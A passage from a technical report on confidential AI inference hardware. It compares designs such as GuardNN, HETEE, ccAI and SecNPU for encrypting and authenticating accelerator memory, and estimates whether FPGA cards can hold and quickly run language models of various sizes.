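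NVIDIA's confidential GPUs use a similar arrangement with an even larger trusted base. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, which protects a whole operating system instead of one program, so the customer still has to trust everything in the virtual machine, including the program that serves the model. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), commands, programs and data cross the PCIe link through a staging area called a "bounce buffer", where they are encrypted and authenticated. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

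### An accelerator that takes orders from anyone

The untrusted host can issue GuardNN's instructions in any order, because Hua and colleagues included none that releases a secret unencrypted.

Suppose the hospital wants to classify a scan with VGG16 on the FPGA prototype with 512 multiplier blocks. GuardNN assumes that one user owns both the scan and the weights, so for now the hospital owns both.

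| Instruction | What the accelerator does | What the host can observe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetPK | Returns its public key and certificate | Both, which are public anyway | 23.1 ms, including InitSession |
| InitSession | Erases old keys and data, agrees on a session key with the hospital, and makes a new key for external memory | The public half of the key exchange | Included above |
| SetWeight | Decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for external memory | Encrypted weights and their size | 43.3 ms |
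| SetInput | Does the same with the scan | The encrypted scan, its size and when it arrived | 0.1 ms |
| Forward, repeated through the network | Computes a layer and stores the encrypted result | The layer's type and size, the memory addresses and the running time | About 111 ms in total |
| ExportOutput | Re-encrypts the classification with the session key | The encrypted classification and its size | 0.01 ms |
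| SignOutput | Signs hashes of the scan, weights, classification and instructions | The signature | 4.8 ms |

The hospital sets up the session and loads the weights only once, which takes about 66 milliseconds. After that, the security instructions add 4.9 milliseconds per scan, nearly all of it for the signature.

Hua and colleagues call these overheads negligible, which is fair for VGG16, where they add only about 4% to the time for each scan. But the prototype's fastest 8-bit version processes a ResNet image in about 28 milliseconds, so signing every result would add about 17% if the accelerator had to wait for each signature. Signing once per batch would reduce this overhead.

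The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has a similar aim for machines that hold valuable model weights. It calls for accelerators that authenticate one another without relying on the host and produce attestations that a remote party can verify without trusting the host.

### Why secrecy can survive wrong instructions

If a network's first layer doubles its input and its second adds 1, an input of 5 should give 11. If the host runs the layers in the wrong order, the result is 12. The hospital receives a wrong answer, but the accelerator still encrypts it with the session key, so the host learns neither the 5 nor the 12.

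A processor enclave has to protect its program's integrity even if the customer cares only about secrecy, because the program is allowed to output unencrypted data. An attacker who altered the program could make it output the scan.

GuardNN lets the host supply one of the numbers that the accelerator uses to decrypt intermediate results. If the number is wrong, decryption produces nonsense, which the accelerator processes and encrypts as usual.

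The hospital has to turn on integrity protection to detect wrong answers. The accelerator then checks its external memory for tampering and keeps a running hash of every instruction and its settings. In the two-layer example, the signed hash would show that the addition came before the doubling, but only if the hospital could compare it with the hash of the correct sequence, which the software company would have to publish. The FPGA prototype lacked the memory checks, so its signatures could not have guaranteed a correct result.

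A signature also reveals a mistake only after the accelerator has done the work. *WADJET* (2026) instead proposes authorising whole jobs on chips that combine a processor with an FPGA.

GuardNN keeps data secret only if the accelerator's timing and memory addresses don't vary with the data. Ordinary image classifiers meet this condition because they do the same multiplications for every scan. Some accelerators save time by skipping values that contribute little, a technique called dynamic pruning. On such a chip, a mostly black scan might finish sooner than a detailed one, and the host could measure the difference. The host could also repeat one layer many times on the same scan to measure more precisely. Language models create more leaks of this kind because the amount of work can depend on the text.

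GuardNN also assumes that the scan and the weights have the same owner, which isn't true when the hospital buys its model from a software company. If the hospital holds the session key, it could work with the host to steal the company's weights. Suppose the first layer's weights are (3, 5) in the first row and (2, 4) in the second. The hospital submits (1, 0) instead of a scan, and the host exports the result after that layer. The hospital decrypts the result and gets (3, 5), the first row of weights. Submitting (0, 1) gives it the second row.

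With two owners, wrong instructions can reveal secrets. The company would need an accelerator that exports only the final classification from the approved instruction sequence. On an FPGA, the company could build that sequence into the circuit, but the circuit would then run only that model.

### A guard in front of ordinary accelerators

A separate trusted device can do the encryption for GPUs that have no encryption circuits. An FPGA suits this job because it can process PCIe traffic directly.

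*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) proposes HETEE, which puts the accelerators under a separate computer called the security controller. The controller manages the PCIe switch that connects the host to the accelerators. When a customer needs protection, the controller reroutes a GPU so that the host can no longer reach it. The host can then only queue encrypted tasks, which request accelerators or deliver a program or data. The controller decrypts them, runs the work and returns encrypted results.

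The same GPU may later work for an unprotected customer, so the controller has to erase it each time it switches between protected and unprotected use. On an NVIDIA Titan X, the standard reset commands took between 53 and 975 milliseconds, but they either cleared only the current program's data or left some parts of the chip in an unknown state. Custom programs could wipe the 12 gigabytes of main memory in 44 milliseconds. Only cutting the power cleared everything, but that took minutes.

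Data also travels unencrypted between the controller and the GPU, so Zhu and colleagues specify a tamper-resistant box around both, possibly with circuits that destroy themselves when someone opens the box.

In tests with six image classifiers, HETEE reduced throughput by an average of 12.34% for inference and 9.87% for training. The time to process one inference request rose by 121.4%, which matters more than throughput to a hospital with an urgent scan. Part of the delay came from the prototype. Its controller could not run NVIDIA's software, so the FPGA decrypted each task and sent the data back to the host, which ran the GPU. The tests therefore give a rough idea of HETEE's speed but do not show that it can keep the host away from commands and data.

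A later version manages all the accelerators in a server rack and moves the GPU software to small servers inside the protected device. Zhu, Hou and colleagues reported in *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2020) that throughput on the large ResNet-152 classifier fell by at most 2.17% for inference and 0.95% for training.

HETEE needs a special PCIe switch, and customers have to adapt their programs to its task queue. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both requirements by placing an FPGA between the server's PCIe slot and a single accelerator. The customer's program and the accelerator's normal driver run in a confidential virtual machine. A small module added to the virtual machine encrypts the data, and the FPGA decrypts it on the other side of the link.

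PCIe traffic consists of packets, each with a header that gives its type, sender, destination and memory address. The FPGA checks these details against its rules to decide how to handle each packet.

| Packet | What the guard does |
|---|---|
| Request from an unauthorised program or device | Blocks it |
| Scans, weights and results | Encrypts or decrypts them and checks for tampering |
| Commands and register settings | Checks for tampering and invalid settings |
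| Interrupts and routine status requests | Passes them on unchanged |

Like Xie and colleagues' design, ccAI protects register settings from changes without hiding them. But in ccAI the guard does the checking, so the accelerator needs no new circuits.

Wang and colleagues tested the guard with three NVIDIA GPUs, an Enflame GPU and a Tenstorrent AI processor, all unmodified. When an NVIDIA A100 ran the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, complete replies took between 0.05% and 5.67% longer, and the delay before the first word grew by up to 6.1%. Before the team batched the guard's messages to the host and sped up the encryption, the same work took roughly eight to ten times as long.

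The processor stays in the TCB even with the guard, because the driver and the unencrypted data are still in the virtual machine. The link between the guard and the accelerator is readable, so ccAI seals both in a chassis with pressure and temperature sensors and includes the sensor status in its attestation. The guard's bitstream needs protection too.

Each ccAI guard serves one accelerator, so equipping a whole data centre would be expensive. Dhar and colleagues designed a shared controller that, in their simulations, could serve 912 accelerators running inference at full speed. It would be a more attractive target, because one fault could expose many customers.

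The hospital's FPGA circuit can encrypt its own traffic, so it has little need for a guard. A guard would be more useful to a hospital that rents an older GPU. The provider would probably install the guard, so the hospital would want an attestation that traces back to the guard's maker and some evidence of who sealed the chassis.

### What the host can still do

None of these designs can stop the host from ignoring requests, withholding results or switching off the power. Zhu et al. exclude such attacks because they are trivial for someone who controls the whole platform. Xie et al. and Wang et al. also exclude them.

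Cryptography does help the hospital tell a missing answer from a false one. If a signed result includes a hash of the scan, the host can't pass off an old classification as the answer to a new scan. A contract is also more useful against refusal than against spying, because the hospital notices at once when results stop arriving. For urgent scans, the hospital should have a second provider ready.

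The host can also learn much from encrypted traffic. Xie and colleagues do not treat the size of the data and model, the running time or the pattern of memory accesses as secrets. GuardNN's host knows the network's structure because it schedules the layers. Hiding the schedule would not be enough to conceal that structure, since Hua and colleagues cite attacks that recovered a network's structure from timing and memory accesses while its weights stayed encrypted. A software company that encrypts its bitstream to hide its design may still reveal the number and size of the layers.

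HETEE leaks less to the host because its controller does the scheduling. Its designers say the host learns only how long a task takes or how much time passes between uploads, but they left a thorough analysis for future work.

The host can tell how busy the hospital's scanners are from the number of uploads, and can distinguish a single X-ray from a CT examination with hundreds of images by their size. The hospital could hide the difference by padding every examination to the same size, but if the largest has 200 images, the accelerator would have to process 200 for every X-ray. Sending dummy scans at regular intervals would hide the number of patients, but would also take extra computing time.

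## Protecting weights and intermediate results in external memory

The FPGAs in Amazon's F1 service have about 48 megabytes of on-chip memory. VGG16's weights alone take up nearly three times that, even at one byte each. The hospital's circuit therefore has to keep most of its weights and intermediate results in separate memory chips on the same board, where the provider or a technician with a probe could read or change them.

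The circuit can encrypt everything it writes to external memory and check everything it reads back. In published tests, this protection has slowed neural networks by between less than 1% and more than 400%. Most of the difference comes from how designers check for tampering, because encryption alone adds little delay.

### Encryption in counter mode

Accelerators usually encrypt external memory with AES in counter mode, which also protects many bitstreams. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, give a formula that amounts to this:

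ciphertext = data XOR AES(key, address, version number)

AES turns the key, the address and the version number into 128 random-looking bits, known as a pad. The version number goes up each time the circuit writes to that address. The circuit encrypts the data by applying XOR with the pad. To decrypt, it computes the same pad and applies XOR again. It can compute the pad while the data is on its way from memory, so decryption adds little delay.

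A pad must never encrypt two different values. Suppose the circuit uses the pad 1001 twice:

| Data | Pad | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 0101 | 1001 | 1100 |
| 0011 | 1001 | 1010 |

The XOR of the two ciphertexts is 0110, which is also the XOR of the two original values, because the pad cancels out. An attacker who can guess one value can then work out the other. The formula for the pad includes the address and the version number, so the pad differs between locations and changes with every write to the same location.

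Many of a neural network's intermediate results are zero, which makes them easy to guess, and encrypting a zero produces the pad itself. Xuan and colleagues therefore warn against reusing a pad within a block. AES produces only 16 bytes at a time, so a 64-byte block needs four pads. If a designer uses one pad for all four parts to save effort, the most common ciphertext in the block is probably an encrypted zero, which reveals the pad and therefore the rest of the block.

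Their remedy also runs AES once per block, but then XORs the result with different round keys, which are numbers AES already derives from its main key. They argue that the resulting pads are unpredictable, but the argument seems to have a gap, because round keys stay the same for as long as the main key does. If the circuit always uses the same round keys in the same positions, the difference between the first and second pads is the same in every block. An attacker who learned that difference from a block of zeros could use it to compare values in other blocks, much as in the example above.

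On a large chip, full AES adds so little area and power that using anything less is hardly worth the risk. Hua and colleagues estimated that 344 small AES engines could match the memory speed of Google's first TPU while adding 0.3% to its area and 1.8% to its power use. Encryption takes up more room on an FPGA. Each of the three AES engines that the GuardNN prototype needed added 8.2% to the accelerator's lookup table use.

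### Altered, moved and replayed data

To detect changes, the circuit also stores a MAC, or tag, with each block. How much the tag has to cover depends on the attack.

| What the attacker does | Example | What the tag has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Alters data | Flips bits in a stored weight | The data |
| Moves data | Swaps two blocks of weights along with their tags | The data and its address |
| Replays data | Puts back an earlier patient's intermediate results with their tags | The data, its address and its current version number |

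Replay is the hardest to prevent because the circuit has to check that the data it reads is the current version. If it keeps the version numbers in external memory, an attacker can put back the old number together with the old data and tag. Keeping all the version numbers on the chip takes too much space. For an F1 FPGA's 64 gigabytes of external memory, even a one-byte version number per 64-byte block would take up a gigabyte.

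Processors have traditionally solved this with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Suppose the memory holds eight blocks. The processor hashes each block, then combines the hashes in pairs to get four, then two, then one. It keeps only this last hash, the root, on the chip. To check a block, the processor hashes it, reads three other hashes from memory and recalculates the root, which won't match the stored one if the block is old. Each doubling of the memory adds one more hash to read, and each write requires updating every hash from the block up to the root. Newer designs build the tree over the version numbers instead of the data, which makes it smaller.

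A processor can cache recently used parts of the tree, which works well for programs that keep returning to the same data, but neural networks tend to stream through large amounts of data without returning to it soon. In *TNPU*, Lee, Kim and colleagues simulated tree-based protection on two neural-network accelerators that share a chip with a processor. Across 14 workloads, it slowed the smaller accelerator by 21.1% on average and the larger by 17.3%. The worst case, a sentiment-analysis network, took 63.2% longer on the smaller accelerator.

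Integrity trees add a lot of overhead on processors too. According to Lee and colleagues, the later server version of Intel's SGX encrypts the whole memory, but its hardware no longer detects tampering or replay by someone with physical access.

### Getting version numbers from a few counters

A processor needs a version number for each block because it cannot predict where a program will write next. A neural network's memory accesses are much more regular, since each layer writes all its results and the next layer reads them. An accelerator typically writes every block of a layer's results the same number of times, so the whole layer can share one version number. GuardNN calculates these numbers from a few counters and needs no hash tree or version numbers in external memory.

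| Counter | Who sets it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Input counter | Accelerator | Goes up by one with each new scan |
| Write counter | Accelerator | Returns to zero with each new scan and goes up by one after each layer writes its results |
| Read counter | Host | Changes to match the results that the next layer needs |
| Weight counter | Accelerator | Goes up by one each time the weights change |

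Suppose the hospital runs a three-layer network. For the first scan, the input counter is 1, and the three layers write their results with the version numbers (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). For the second scan, they use (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2), so the new results can overwrite the first scan's at the same addresses without repeating a pad. When a new session begins, all the counters return to zero, so the accelerator also makes a new memory key to keep the pads from repeating.

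The second layer reads what the first layer wrote, so it needs the version number (1, 0) again. The host supplies this number through the read counter, which affects only decryption. The accelerator encrypts with its own counters, which the host cannot roll back.

Integrity takes more care because a dishonest host could put back old results and supply the matching old version number, which would make the tag valid. The hospital would have to catch the substitution by checking GuardNN's signed record of instructions.

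Weights are simpler to protect than intermediate results because they do not change during inference. They can all share one constant version number, and an attacker has no older version from the same session to put back.

Training also changes the weights. The accelerator first runs a batch of examples through the network layer by layer, as in inference. It then works backwards from the network's errors to calculate gradients, which indicate how to adjust the weights. It has to store each layer's results and their gradients.

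For the first batch, the three layers again write their results with version numbers (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The gradients reuse these version numbers in reverse order, which is safe because they have different addresses and therefore different pads. The accelerator then updates the weights and increases the weight counter from 1 to 2. If an attacker restores the old weights, their tags fail when the accelerator checks them against version 2.

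*MGX* (2020) shows that the method also works beyond ordinary neural networks. An accelerator can still calculate its version numbers when it skips unimportant values through dynamic pruning, decodes H.264 video or assembles genomes.

Lee and colleagues keep the version numbers in a processor enclave instead. A program in the enclave assigns a version number to each tensor, which is an array of numbers such as a layer's results, and supplies it whenever the accelerator reads or writes that tensor. When a tensor is too large for the accelerator's own memory, the program splits it into tiles with separate version numbers and merges them after the layer finishes. The table of version numbers took up 1.3 kilobytes on average and 7.5 at most. Compared with a hash tree, the scheme improved performance by 10.0% on the smaller accelerator and 7.5% on the larger one, but it was still roughly a tenth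 slower than running without protection.

The enclave adds the processor and its program to the trusted computing base. Lee and colleagues also encrypt the accelerator's memory with AES-XTS, which uses the address but no version number. Writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker can tell when a value has not changed.

### Choosing chunk sizes for each memory region

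Even without a tree, the circuit has to store and read the tags. Designers can reduce this traffic by having each tag cover a larger chunk of data, but the circuit then has to read the whole chunk to check any part of it. With 16-byte tags, the overheads are as follows.

| Chunk size | Extra data for tags | Data read to use just 64 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 25% | 80 bytes |
| 512 bytes | 3.1% | 528 bytes |
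| 4 kilobytes | 0.4% | 4,112 bytes |

Large chunks suit weights, which an accelerator reads in long runs, but they can be awkward for intermediate results. GuardNN uses 512-byte chunks because its prototype writes that much at a time. *Seculator* (2022) objects that this forces the next layer to read data in the order the previous layer wrote it, which is impractical for modern image networks whose layers process data in different orders.

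ShEF lets the designer divide memory into regions and protect each one differently. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the DNNWeaver accelerator running LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They split the weights into 4-kilobyte chunks without version counters, since the accelerator only reads the weights. They split the intermediate results, which the accelerator rewrites often and in small pieces, into 64-byte chunks, each with a version counter on the chip.

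The intermediate results took up about a megabyte, and their counters 16 kilobytes. On a read, the circuit fetches only the data and its tag, whereas a hash tree could require several more reads. Counters are practical here because FPGAs have more on-chip memory than processors usually reserve for security, and only a small region needs counters.

These figures imply one byte per counter. A one-byte counter returns to its starting value after 256 writes, and an old chunk could then pass as current. A long session would need larger counters, or a new key before any chunk reached that limit.

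### What the experiments measured

Researchers have tested these methods on different networks, with different levels of protection, and often only in simulation. A running time of 1.10 in the table means the protected version took 10% longer.

| Experiment | Workload | Protection | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated VTA (Xie and colleagues) | Two convolutional layers | Encryption and tags | 1.07 to 1.11 |
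| Simulated VTA | Two fully connected layers | Encryption and tags | 5.4 |
| Simulated VTA | The same fully connected layers | Encryption only | 1.11 |
| ShEF on Amazon F1 (Zhao and colleagues) | One convolutional layer | Encryption and tags | 1.20 to 1.35 |
| ShEF on Amazon F1 | LeNet on DNNWeaver | Encryption, tags and some counters | 3.20 to 3.83 |
| ShEF on Amazon F1 | LeNet, with a parallel MAC for the weights | The same | 2.31 |
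| GuardNN on an FPGA (Hua and colleagues) | Four image classifiers | Encryption only | At most 1.031 |
| GuardNN in simulation | Nine networks, inference | Encryption and tags | 1.05 on average |
| Standard processor method in simulation | The same nine networks | Encryption, tags and a hash tree | 1.25 on average |

Xie and colleagues added their encryption engine to VTA, an open-source accelerator. The GuardNN paper gives the average overhead for simulated inference as "1.05%" in its text, but lists it as 1.05 times, which means 5%, in its comparison with other systems.

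In the same simulation, GuardNN increased memory traffic by 2.4% during inference and 2.3% during training, compared with 35.3% and 37.8% for the standard method. Since memory often limits an accelerator's speed, Hua and colleagues attribute most of the standard method's slowdown to this extra traffic.

### Why the slowdowns differ so much

How much decrypting and checking weights slows the accelerator depends heavily on the amount of computation per weight. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across an image and reuses each weight at every position. The fourth layer of AlexNet, one of the two that Xie and colleagues tested, uses each weight at 169 positions. Each weight needs decrypting and checking only when it arrives from memory, and the accelerator can do other calculations in the meantime. A fully connected layer uses each weight only once per image, so the accelerator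 has little other work to do while it waits.

The MAC circuit in the VTA test made this wait much longer. It took eight clock cycles to process 16 bytes and could not start on the next 16 until it had finished. The smaller fully connected layer has about 16.8 million weights. At one byte each, they fill about a million 16-byte pieces, which take about 8.4 million cycles to authenticate. Without protection, the whole layer took 2.4 million cycles. The AES circuit could work on several pieces at once, which is why encryption alone added 11%.

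ShEF's LeNet test had a related problem, because DNNWeaver had to wait for the circuit to authenticate each 4-kilobyte chunk of weights before requesting more. The standard HMAC processes a chunk in sequence, so using large chunks to reduce tag traffic also lengthened the wait. Zhao and colleagues replaced HMAC with PMAC, which can process parts of a chunk in parallel. This cut the running time from 3.20 to 2.31 times that of the unprotected version. The PMAC circuit used about two and a half times as many lookup tables, but still only about 1% of the FPGA.

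GuardNN's FPGA prototype left out tags, so its 3.1% overhead is not comparable with ShEF's results. The encryption overhead also rose as the accelerator got faster. For ResNet, it was 1.2% with 128 multiplier blocks and 8-bit numbers, but 3.1% with 1,024 blocks and 6-bit numbers, because the three AES engines could not keep up.

Processing scans in batches would help with fully connected layers. If the accelerator uses each weight for 16 scans before discarding it, it only has to check that weight once for all 16. A hospital could do this with routine scans, but an urgent scan would have to wait for the batch to fill.

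None of these experiments measured the system the hospital needs, which is a complete image classifier on a cloud FPGA with GuardNN's counters and a fast MAC circuit. ShEF's convolution test comes closest because it used both encryption and tags on real F1 hardware. A slowdown of 20% to 35% is therefore a more cautious planning figure than GuardNN's 5%, which comes from a simulation of a different chip.

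### One tag for a whole layer

Once the version numbers and the tree are gone, the tags account for most of the remaining memory traffic. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this traffic by using XOR to combine all the tags in a layer into one. The accelerator keeps only this combined tag, which is small enough to store on the chip. As it reads the layer's data, it recalculates the combined tag, and at the end it compares the result with the stored one.

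XOR gives the same total in any order. If three blocks have the tags 0110, 1010 and 0011, the total is 1111 however an attacker rearranges them. The accelerator therefore has to include each block's layer and position when it calculates the tag, so that moving a block changes its tag.

Neighbouring pieces of an image often overlap, so a layer may read some data twice. XORing the same tag into the total twice cancels it out, which would make the total wrong even if nobody had tampered with the data. The 2026 version of the work uses a block size that evenly divides both the shared and unshared parts. For example, if pieces of 12 and 20 values share 4, they have 8 and 16 unshared values. The largest number that divides 4, 8 and 16 is 4, so the accelerator uses blocks of 4 and can count each block once.

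Xuan and colleagues compared this method with two others on a simulated version of Google's first TPU, running 13 networks.

| Method | Slowdown with 64-byte blocks | Slowdown with 512-byte blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Hash tree, as in SGX | 22.04% | 8.49% |
| Calculated version numbers, as in MGX | 10.93% | 4.28% |

Combined tags slowed the chip by less than 1% and increased memory traffic by 0.12%. However, the accelerator uses the data before it has verified that nobody changed it. The check finishes at the end of the layer or, if a single tag covers all the model's weights, at the end of the whole inference. A hospital can accept this as long as the accelerator withholds the classification until the check succeeds.

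The 4.28% is close to the 5% that Hua and colleagues found for a similar method, and the 22.04% is close to their 25% for hash trees. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both teams modelled the same TPU with versions of the same simulator, SCALE-Sim. Most of the networks in the 2026 comparison are also small and old by current standards.

### Language models

Language models are harder to protect without a large slowdown. They write a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally read their weights again for each token. When a model serves one user, the hardware has a lot of data to check and little computation to hide the delay, as with a fully connected layer processing one image.

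Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SecNPU*, simulated memory protection for models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters. Their design has eight parallel MAC circuits, each processing 64 bytes of a 512-byte block, and the accelerator does all its checking without help from the processor. The design slowed inference by 13.3% on average compared with no protection, while one modelled on TNPU slowed it by 70.9% and one modelled on the more recent TensorTEE by 38.0%.

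The comparison is unfavourable to TNPU because Lee and colleagues designed it for accelerators on the same chip as the processor, whereas Peng and colleagues simulated an accelerator on a separate card, where every request to the processor crosses the PCIe link. The 13.3% overhead is more informative because it shows that even a design made for language models was noticeably slowed.

SecNPU also shortens the wait before a reply begins. An accelerator first processes the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of computation but leaves the memory relatively idle. SecNPU transfers the tags during this time and checks them only once the model starts writing the rest of its reply. Together with other changes, this made replies begin 1.61 times as fast as in the TensorTEE-style design. However, the first token may reach the user before the accelerator has checked the data that produced it. A service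 that needs reliable answers would have to hold that token back, losing some of the time saved.

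## Fitting large models onto an FPGA

The hospital's scan classifier fits easily in a rented FPGA's external memory, but language models are much larger. If the hospital also wants a language model to summarise patients' records, it first has to know whether the FPGA card can hold the model and generate text at a useful speed.

### Memory capacity

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, 8 GB at 8 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits.

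The model also needs room for its key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token it has read or written. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes each, this takes 131 kilobytes per token, or 4.3 GB for a patient record of 32,768 tokens.

*Cruella* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model accelerator on the Alveo U55C, an AMD card with 16 GB of fast memory. Two 8-billion-parameter models ran on it at 16 bits with a short text but ran out of memory at 16,000 tokens. Storing most of the weights in 4 bits freed enough space for the longer text.

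Using fewer bits per number makes the model less accurate. In the same tests, 4-bit weights raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by between 1.2% and 10%. Cutting the cached values and the calculations on them to 4 bits reduced accuracy far more. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, Llama-3.1-8B's score for 32,000-token texts fell from 92.7% to 58.2%. With 8 bits it was still 91.8%. A hospital with long records could therefore use 4-bit weights but should keep the cache at 8 bits or more.

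The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 70 GB at 8 bits each. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 F1 Instances, Customizable FPGAs for Hardware Acceleration* (2017), each F1 FPGA had 64 gibibytes of memory, which is 68.7 GB, so the weights would not fit even with an empty cache. At 4 bits they would take 35 GB and fit. The largest open models are far too large to fit. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take roughly 1.5 terabytes even at about 4 bits each.

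### Speed

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so memory bandwidth limits how fast it can write a single text:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth depends mainly on the type of memory. AMD lists 77 GB/s for its Alveo U250 card, which uses DDR4, the ordinary memory in servers of its generation. The newer Alveo V80 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the FPGA, and AMD lists its peak bandwidth as 820 GB/s. NVIDIA lists 19,200 GB/s for its current Rubin GPU.

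| Device | Fast memory | Bandwidth | Limit for an 8 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alveo U250 (FPGA with DDR4) | 64 GB | 77 GB/s | 9.6 tokens/s |
| Alveo U55C (FPGA with HBM) | 16 GB | 460 GB/s | 58 tokens/s |
| Alveo V80 (FPGA with HBM) | 32 GB | 820 GB/s | 103 tokens/s |
| NVIDIA Rubin (GPU) | 288 GB | 19,200 GB/s | 2,400 tokens/s |

People read roughly five or six tokens a second, so even the DDR4 card could generate text fast enough for one reader. With a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, it would generate only about two tokens a second.

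The accelerator also reads the cache for every token. With 32,768 tokens of patient history in a 16-bit cache, the V80 would read 12.3 GB per token instead of 8 GB, which would lower its limit from 103 tokens per second to 67.

Mixture-of-experts models can beat the limit for a dense model of the same size because they use only some of their weights for each token. GPT-OSS-20B has more than twice as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, but Yang and colleagues' accelerator reads fewer bytes per token when running it. All the weights still have to fit in memory.

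As with scans, processing texts in batches raises total output but doesn't process any single text faster. GPUs benefit more from batching than FPGAs do because they have far more arithmetic capacity. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that FPGAs can't compete in large-batch cloud serving or training, but suit small devices and services that need quick answers for one user at a time.

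Adding cards increases capacity more easily than speed. Three V80s could hold 70 GB of weights between them. If each held a third of the layers, every token would pass through the cards in turn, so a single text would still be limited to about 12 tokens a second. Dividing each layer among the three cards could in theory triple that, but the cards would have to exchange results at every layer and encrypt those exchanges, because a technician could probe the cables.

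### Encrypting data at the speed of memory

Everything the accelerator reads from untrusted memory has to pass through a decryption circuit. An AES core that accepts one 16-byte block per clock cycle handles 3.2 GB/s at 200 MHz, so matching the V80's memory bandwidth of 820 GB/s would take about 256 cores.

The GuardNN prototype by Hua and colleagues used an encryption core with about 9,000 lookup tables, so 256 cores would need 2.3 million. AMD's *Alveo V80 Data Center Accelerator Cards Data Sheet* (2024) lists 2.6 million lookup tables for the whole V80. It also lists 5.6 million "system logic cells", but those are a different unit, and dividing by that figure would make encryption appear to use less than half the share of the chip that it does.

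| Card | AES cores needed at full bandwidth | Lookup tables for those cores | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alveo U250 | 24 | 0.22 million | 13% |
| Alveo U55C | 144 | 1.3 million | 99% |
| Alveo V80 | 256 | 2.3 million | 89% |

The prototype needed only three AES cores because its accelerator used much less bandwidth. Its overhead of a few percent therefore does not carry over to a chip with HBM.

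These figures cover only encryption. The parallel MAC circuit that Zhao and colleagues built for ShEF takes 10,180 lookup tables. If each MAC circuit could keep up with one AES core, 256 of them would take another 2.6 million lookup tables, as many as the entire V80 has.

ShEF's AES cores are smaller than GuardNN's, at up to 2,898 lookup tables, but the larger version would need about three times as many lookup tables as GuardNN's core for the same throughput. It can look up 16 bytes at once, enough for about one of the cipher's ten rounds per cycle, so it would be roughly a tenth as fast.

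Yang and colleagues' accelerator generates 36.8 tokens a second with Llama-3.1-8B, but encrypting the model's weights would reduce that to roughly 25. The complete design uses 661,000 of the U55C's 1.3 million lookup tables. The unused half of the chip has room for about 71 AES cores, which could decrypt about 210 GB/s at the design's clock speed. The accelerator reads weights at about 350 GB/s, so decryption would limit its speed.

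Even that is optimistic, because it assumes a designer could use every free lookup table. The design tools also have to find paths for the wires between the tables. Yang and colleagues had to halve the width of one unit because the tools could not wire up the full-width version in its part of the chip, although much of the FPGA was still empty.

### Reducing the cost of encryption

The simplest remedy is to accept a lower speed. Ten tokens a second is still faster than most people read, and for an 8 GB model it requires decrypting 80 GB/s. That takes 25 AES cores, which together use 225,000 lookup tables, about a sixth of the U55C's total. Reducing the weights from 8 bits to 4 would also halve the data to decrypt.

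A faster clock proportionally reduces the number of cores needed. At 400 MHz, 128 cores would be enough for the V80, though they would still occupy 44% of it. Current language-model circuits run at about half that speed. Yang and colleagues' design runs at 185 MHz and the one in *SkipOPU* (2026) at 225 MHz. A designer could give the AES cores their own faster clock, but more than a hundred fast cores would be difficult to fit around an accelerator that is already hard to wire.

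Chip makers can also build AES engines permanently into the silicon, where they take up much less space. The V80 has three, each rated at 400 gigabits a second. Together they handle 150 GB/s, or 18% of the HBM bandwidth, which would limit an 8 GB model to 19 tokens a second. AMD built them mainly for network traffic. On a rented card, the hospital's circuit could use them only if the provider's shell gave it access.

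According to AMD (2026), the memory controllers in its next-generation Versal Premium Gen 2 encrypt external memory without using any programmable logic. The standard chips are already shipping. A version with 32 GB of memory inside the package, at 288 GB/s, is due to reach its first customers at the end of 2026 and enter production in the second half of 2027. That bandwidth would limit an 8 GB model to 36 tokens a second.

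Such a controller would stop a technician with a probe but might not stop the cloud provider. The data reaches the controller unencrypted, so a shell between the hospital's circuit and the controller could read it. Encryption alone also doesn't protect the hospital against replay.

Another option is to leave HBM unencrypted because it is inside the chip package, as Graviton does for GPUs. Zhao and colleagues reject this for cloud FPGAs because the shell can intercept traffic to HBM. Their objection would not apply to a card without a provider's shell. The hospital could buy a V80 for $9,495 and run it in its own building, but then it would no longer be outsourcing the work.

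Weights that never leave the chip need no memory encryption. *TerEffic* (2025) stores ternary weights, which can be only −1, 0 or 1, at 1.6 bits each in the FPGA's own memory. AMD's U280 card has room for about 210 million of them, so a model with 370 million parameters needs more than one card. The links between cards carry up to 200 gigabits a second, which eight AES cores could encrypt. But an 8-billion-parameter model would need 39 cards, and its designers would have to train it to work with ternary weights.

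### Current language-model accelerators

Several recent designs run models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on a single FPGA. Yang and colleagues keep some of the weights at 16 bits. *SwiftKV* (2026) uses 4-bit weights throughout and compares its results with those of two earlier accelerators, EdgeLLM and FlightLLM. All the cards in the table have 460 GB/s of bandwidth.

| Design | Model | Weights | Card | Tokens/s | Power |
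|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit and 16-bit | One U55C | 36.8 | 67.4 W |
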